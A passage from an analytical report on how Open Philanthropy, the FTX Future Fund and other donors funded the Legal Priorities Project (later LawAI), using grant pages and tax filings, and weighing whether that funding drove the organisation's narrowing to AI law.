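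By October 2024, Open Philanthropy's grant pages had also stopped giving the investigator's name and the plan. That month, it recommended $846,265 to the Vista Institute for AI Policy, which tries to build up AI law and policy as an academic field. The grant page had two sentences and described the purpose only as "operational costs and field-building activities". The page for the Touro grant, which was less than a fortieth of the size, also had two sentences. Short pages were thus ordinary, and the short LPP pages don't show that Open Philanthropy had a low opinion of LPP or wanted to hide something.

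Through the UCLA grant, Open Philanthropy was paying legal scholars to study advanced AI more than a year before anybody had the idea for LPP, so its interest in the subject didn't depend on LPP's change of agenda. LPP's founders could have known from the start that money for such work was available, but that doesn't mean the prospect of funding influenced them. Open Philanthropy's 2023 description of LPP shows that it was also willing to support a group that worked on biology.

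### Grants under the name LawAI

All three known grant pages use LawAI's old name, the Legal Priorities Project. Funding may still have continued after August 2023, because Open Philanthropy did not publish every grant, and its successor, Coefficient Giving, promises in *Our Process for Publishing Grants* to publish only the "vast majority" of each fund's grants. Entries usually appear within a few months of an award, some cover several similar grants, and the funder stopped writing summary pages in mid-2025.

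Open Philanthropy might also make an exception for a grantee like LawAI and leave a grant unpublished. One of its stated reasons for not publishing a grant was that publicity could help the opponents of a recipient that worked on contentious political issues. LawAI's advice to Congress on whether states may regulate AI would fit that description. An unpublished grant is therefore possible, but this isn't evidence that there was one.

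Tax filings give a stronger reason not to assume the grant pages are complete. According to Grantable, the National Philanthropic Trust paid Legal Priorities Inc, the organisation's legal entity, $4,974,689 in 2024. The trust holds money for many donors besides Open Philanthropy, and the filings don't show who advised this payment. If it was Open Philanthropy, the three public pages cover only about a twentieth of the money it directed to the organisation in 2023 and 2024.

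## How much the grants mattered among LPP's funders

Open Philanthropy's three grants made up about 29% of LPP's revenue in 2023, if LPP recorded all $279,000 that year. They made up only 2.5% of the total revenue of LPP and LawAI from 2020 to 2024. The money was important for about a year and has mattered little since, unless Open Philanthropy also gave some of the anonymous donations received in 2024.

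The figures below come from tax filings in ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer database. The filings are in the name of Legal Priorities Inc, but they also cover LawAI, because LawAI's donation page gives the same tax number.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $156,499 | $50,388 | $106,111 |
| 2021 | $750,428 | $439,049 | $413,824 |
| 2022 | $1,458,617 | $1,144,643 | $727,798 |
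| 2023 | $963,314 | $1,116,668 | $225,945 |
| 2024 | $7,852,814 | $2,055,293 | $6,023,466 |

The share for 2023 could be lower than 29%, because Grantable lists the $75,000 fellowship grant under 2024. If LPP also counted it in 2024, the other two grants made up about 21% of its 2023 revenue. US charities normally record an unconditional grant when the donor promises it, even if the donor pays later, so either figure is possible.

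LPP had $225,945 in reserve at the end of 2023, less than two and a half months of spending. Without Open Philanthropy's grants, and with the same spending, it would have ended the year somewhere between $22,000 in hand and $53,000 in debt. In practice, LPP would have foreseen the shortfall and made cuts or found another donor. But a cut of that size would have hurt, since the $170,000 in general support was more than the $118,002 that Matthijs Maas, its senior researcher on AI, earned that year.

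### The funders before 2023

LPP had larger backers before Open Philanthropy. Ben Delo's gifts got it started, and three other funders followed. By July 2022, the FTX Future Fund had given it nearly $1.2 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $260,000, and EA Funds more than $130,000, according to LPP's EA Forum entry.

The Future Fund, a charitable fund financed mainly by FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, gave LPP more than four times as much as Open Philanthropy's three grants combined. If LPP booked all of it in 2022, it made up about four fifths of that year's revenue. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and contributions to LPP fell by 40% the following year.

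In July 2022, a further FTX grant of $137,500 went to an essay contest that LPP ran on how US cost-benefit analysis should account for existential risks, according to *ftx grants*, a data file of the fund's awards. The fund hoped the essays would contribute to a revision of Circular A-4, which guides federal agencies in weighing the costs and benefits of a rule. LPP later listed the contest among its problems for the year because poor timing might have reduced its effect. The $137,500 may or may not be part of the $1.2 million.

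The collapse may also explain why LPP's net assets fell by $501,853 in 2023, when its deficit was only $153,354. Some other adjustment accounts for the remaining $348,000 or so. FTX's bankruptcy administrators were trying to recover its donations, so LPP may have returned FTX money or written off a promised payment, but this is only a guess.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants funded mostly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. LawAI does not appear among its grantees for 2025 or 2026, though it may not have applied. The fund still supports legal work on AI. Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder in the 2026 round, and $553,000 of Moskovitz's money went to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, about twice the total of Open Philanthropy's three grants to LPP.

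### Two outside assessments

EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund gave LPP $135,000 in early 2021, or 18% of LPP's revenue that year. Daniel Eth, a guest manager at the fund, explained the decision in EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) at far greater length than Open Philanthropy explained any of its grants to LPP.

LPP wanted to hire two researchers, Suzanne Van Arsdale and Renan Araújo, and an operations manager, Alfredo Parra. Eth skimmed the whole research agenda, read some of it closely, including the chapter on biological risk, and thought it was high quality. Eth particularly liked that LPP could present strange-sounding longtermist ideas without putting people off. Eth also gave LPP's academic credentials more weight than usual, because people judging legal arguments tend to care who is making them.

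Eth was less convinced that the work would change anything. LPP hoped its research would influence policymakers, but Eth suspected that principled academic arguments rarely cause a policy, even when politicians cite them to justify it. The case for the grant was that LPP's plan was plausible enough to test. If it failed, the fund would have wasted some money and effort but still learned something about a kind of work few people had tried.

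This is a reasonable argument for a first grant to a young organisation, but it weakens with each renewal, since later funders should be able to ask for the test's results. Later events also supported Eth's doubt, as by 2023 LPP itself had decided to write fewer academic papers and more reports for decision-makers. They gave less support to Eth's hope that LPP would improve longtermism's reputation, since LPP was by then worried that this reputation might harm its own work.

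The grant paid for research that had little to do with AI. Van Arsdale was to study dual-use research, which can help both medicine and weapons, and Araújo was to study how constitutions protect future generations. Eth considered the risk that studying dual-use research could spread harmful information, but was reassured by how carefully Van Arsdale had treated the problem in the agenda. Van Arsdale later moved to AI along with the organisation and co-wrote a LawAI paper on using computing power as a threshold for regulation.

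Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving away part of their wealth, recommends LawAI in *Institute for Law and AI (LawAI)* for combining research, advice to policymakers and training, and for supplying legal expertise that lawmakers lack. The charity adds that people trained by LawAI have gone on to influential positions, and that LawAI could use considerably more money, including for operations staff.

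These are good reasons if they are true, but Founders Pledge offers no example of a law that LawAI improved and mentions no doubts. It is trying to attract donors, whereas Eth was accounting for money already committed. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* confirms that the organization has also funded LawAI, but gives no amount. An outsider can learn more about LPP's weaknesses from the few paragraphs Eth wrote in 2021 than from anything LPP's later funders have published.

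### The jump in 2024

LawAI's revenue in 2024 was eight times LPP's revenue in 2023. Most of the increase came through the National Philanthropic Trust, which sponsors donor-advised funds and very probably paid the $34,000 litigation grant. Grantable lists $4,974,689 from the trust under 2024. Both figures come from Grantable's compilation of the trust's tax filings.

"2024" here means the trust's financial year, which ran from July 2023 to June 2024 according to National Philanthropic Trust's *The 2024 Annual Report*. The grant count confirms this, since Grantable's *National Philanthropic Trust* lists 18,583 grants for 2024 and GrantWatch's *National Philanthropic Trust* gives the same number for the year ending June 2024. Some of the money could therefore have reached LPP in late 2023. But LPP's contributions from all donors in 2023 totaled only $870,664, so at least $4.1 million must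 belong to calendar year 2024.

The $170,000 in general support could be part of the $4,974,689. Open Philanthropy recommended the grant in June 2023, and if the trust paid it a few weeks later, the payment fell in the trust's 2024 financial year. US charities report their total grants to each recipient, which would explain why Grantable doesn't list the $170,000 separately.

The adviser for the rest is much harder to identify. Open Philanthropy is an obvious candidate, because it had probably used the trust to pay LPP before, and few donors give millions of dollars for legal research on AI. But the trust paid out more than $5 billion that year for many donors, and less than a thousandth of that went to LPP. Open Philanthropy also published a page for a $34,000 grant, so it would be odd, though not impossible, for it to leave out one of several million dollars.

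Open Philanthropy supplied about 3% of the organisation's revenue in 2023 and 2024 if it recommended only the three known grants, but nearly 60% if it also advised everything that came through the trust. Neither figure is established. The $34,000 payment matches the February grant, but that match is no evidence about a payment almost 150 times as large.

Only part of the other money from 2024 can be traced. Grantable lists $245,000 from Vanguard Charitable, another sponsor of donor-advised funds, and $15,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, for research into global institutions. At least $2.4 million of the year's contributions is missing from Grantable's profile. Some of this may have come from individuals or foreign foundations, which file no such returns in the United States, or from grants that a funder reported in a later financial year.

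Before 2023 all the organisation's revenue came from contributions, but it then began to earn money from services, reporting $92,650 in 2023 and $151,273 in 2024. These were probably research fees, since LPP had been considering paid work for other organisations, mainly those concerned with advanced AI.

LawAI spent $5.1 million in 2025, about 71% of it on staff, according to its annual report. At that rate, Open Philanthropy's three grants together would cover about 20 days. The reserves from 2024 were enough for about 14 months, a far more comfortable position than LPP's two years earlier.

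### LawAI's independence

In its report for 2025, LawAI thanks "foundations and individual donors" but names none of them and gives no amounts. It describes its supporters as diverse and says donations help it remain "independent of commercial or political influences".

This is fairly believable on the commercial side. LawAI counts industry among its consulting clients, but all its services together brought in only 1.9% of its revenue in 2024. The two OpenAI employees on LPP's board, Cullen O'Keefe and Jade Leung, left the board in September 2023, although O'Keefe then joined the staff as director of research. None of the board members named in LawAI's 2025 report has a listed post at an AI company.

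LawAI's statement doesn't cover independence from donors. A single donor may have supplied more than half of LawAI's 2024 revenue. This need not have affected any of its conclusions, but a legislator who takes LawAI's advice might reasonably want to know who that donor was.

### Whether funders caused the narrowing

LPP had good financial reasons to work on whatever its donors cared about most. In its report for 2022, it acknowledged that it had relied mainly on a few large grantmakers in effective altruism, some of which had recently cut back. It wanted other sources of money, but thought these were, almost by definition, hard to find for neglected topics. It needed at least $1.1 million in 2023 to continue at its current size. Contributions that year fell more than $200,000 short, even with Open Philanthropy's help.

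LPP, however, said that its shift towards AI began in 2022, before any of the three grants, and none of the five reasons it gave was about money. The timing rules out the grants as the original cause, but not the funder's influence, because an applicant can adapt to what it expects a funder to want long before any money arrives. LPP's stated reasons don't rule out that influence either, since an organisation wouldn't normally tell the public that it had changed direction to please donors.

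LPP's record with its earlier applications is better evidence. By the end of 2022 it had applied for 14 grants, of which funders had approved ten in full and three in part, with one still pending. So no funder had rejected an application outright, and at least one of the approved grants was for biology and constitutional law. LPP also had enough money to invite more people to its 2022 summer institute than its venue and staff could handle, and said that its main difficulty was hiring senior researchers. This doesn't look like an organisation whose broad agenda had stopped attracting donors. (The record may flatter it a little, since funders often discourage weak applications before anyone submits them.)

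The later step, from working mostly on AI to working only on AI, is easier to link to funding. LPP took it after its largest funder had collapsed and while its reserves were shrinking, and its published reasons don't fully explain it. If donors influenced the agenda, they probably did so here, by making it harder to keep working on a second subject. But a team that small had practical reasons to specialise anyway, which could explain the change without pressure from anyone.

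The only documented case of Open Philanthropy influencing LPP came through a survey, not a grant. The survey found that in-person events were good at getting people involved, which was part of the reason LPP started its summer institute. It affected how LPP trained people, but not which risks LPP worked on.

Funders could also have affected LPP's growth without influencing its decision to focus on AI. If LPP chose AI entirely for its own reasons, and donors who already cared about AI then gave it several million dollars, the money would explain why it grew so quickly afterwards. It would also make the choice harder to reverse, because an institute with 28 people hired to work on AI law can't easily return to pandemics. The order of events fits this account well, since the big increase in funding came after LPP had narrowed its agenda.

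Internal documents could help show whether funders influenced LPP's priorities or simply agreed with them. LPP's staff spent several months discussing its theory of change, and dated drafts might show whether AI became a higher priority before or after conversations with donors. LPP's grant proposals from 2023 would be even more useful. If a funder turned down a proposal on biology and LPP then dropped the subject, that would be strong evidence of influence. Agreement would be the better explanation if LPP declined an offer to fund such work because it considered AI more urgent.
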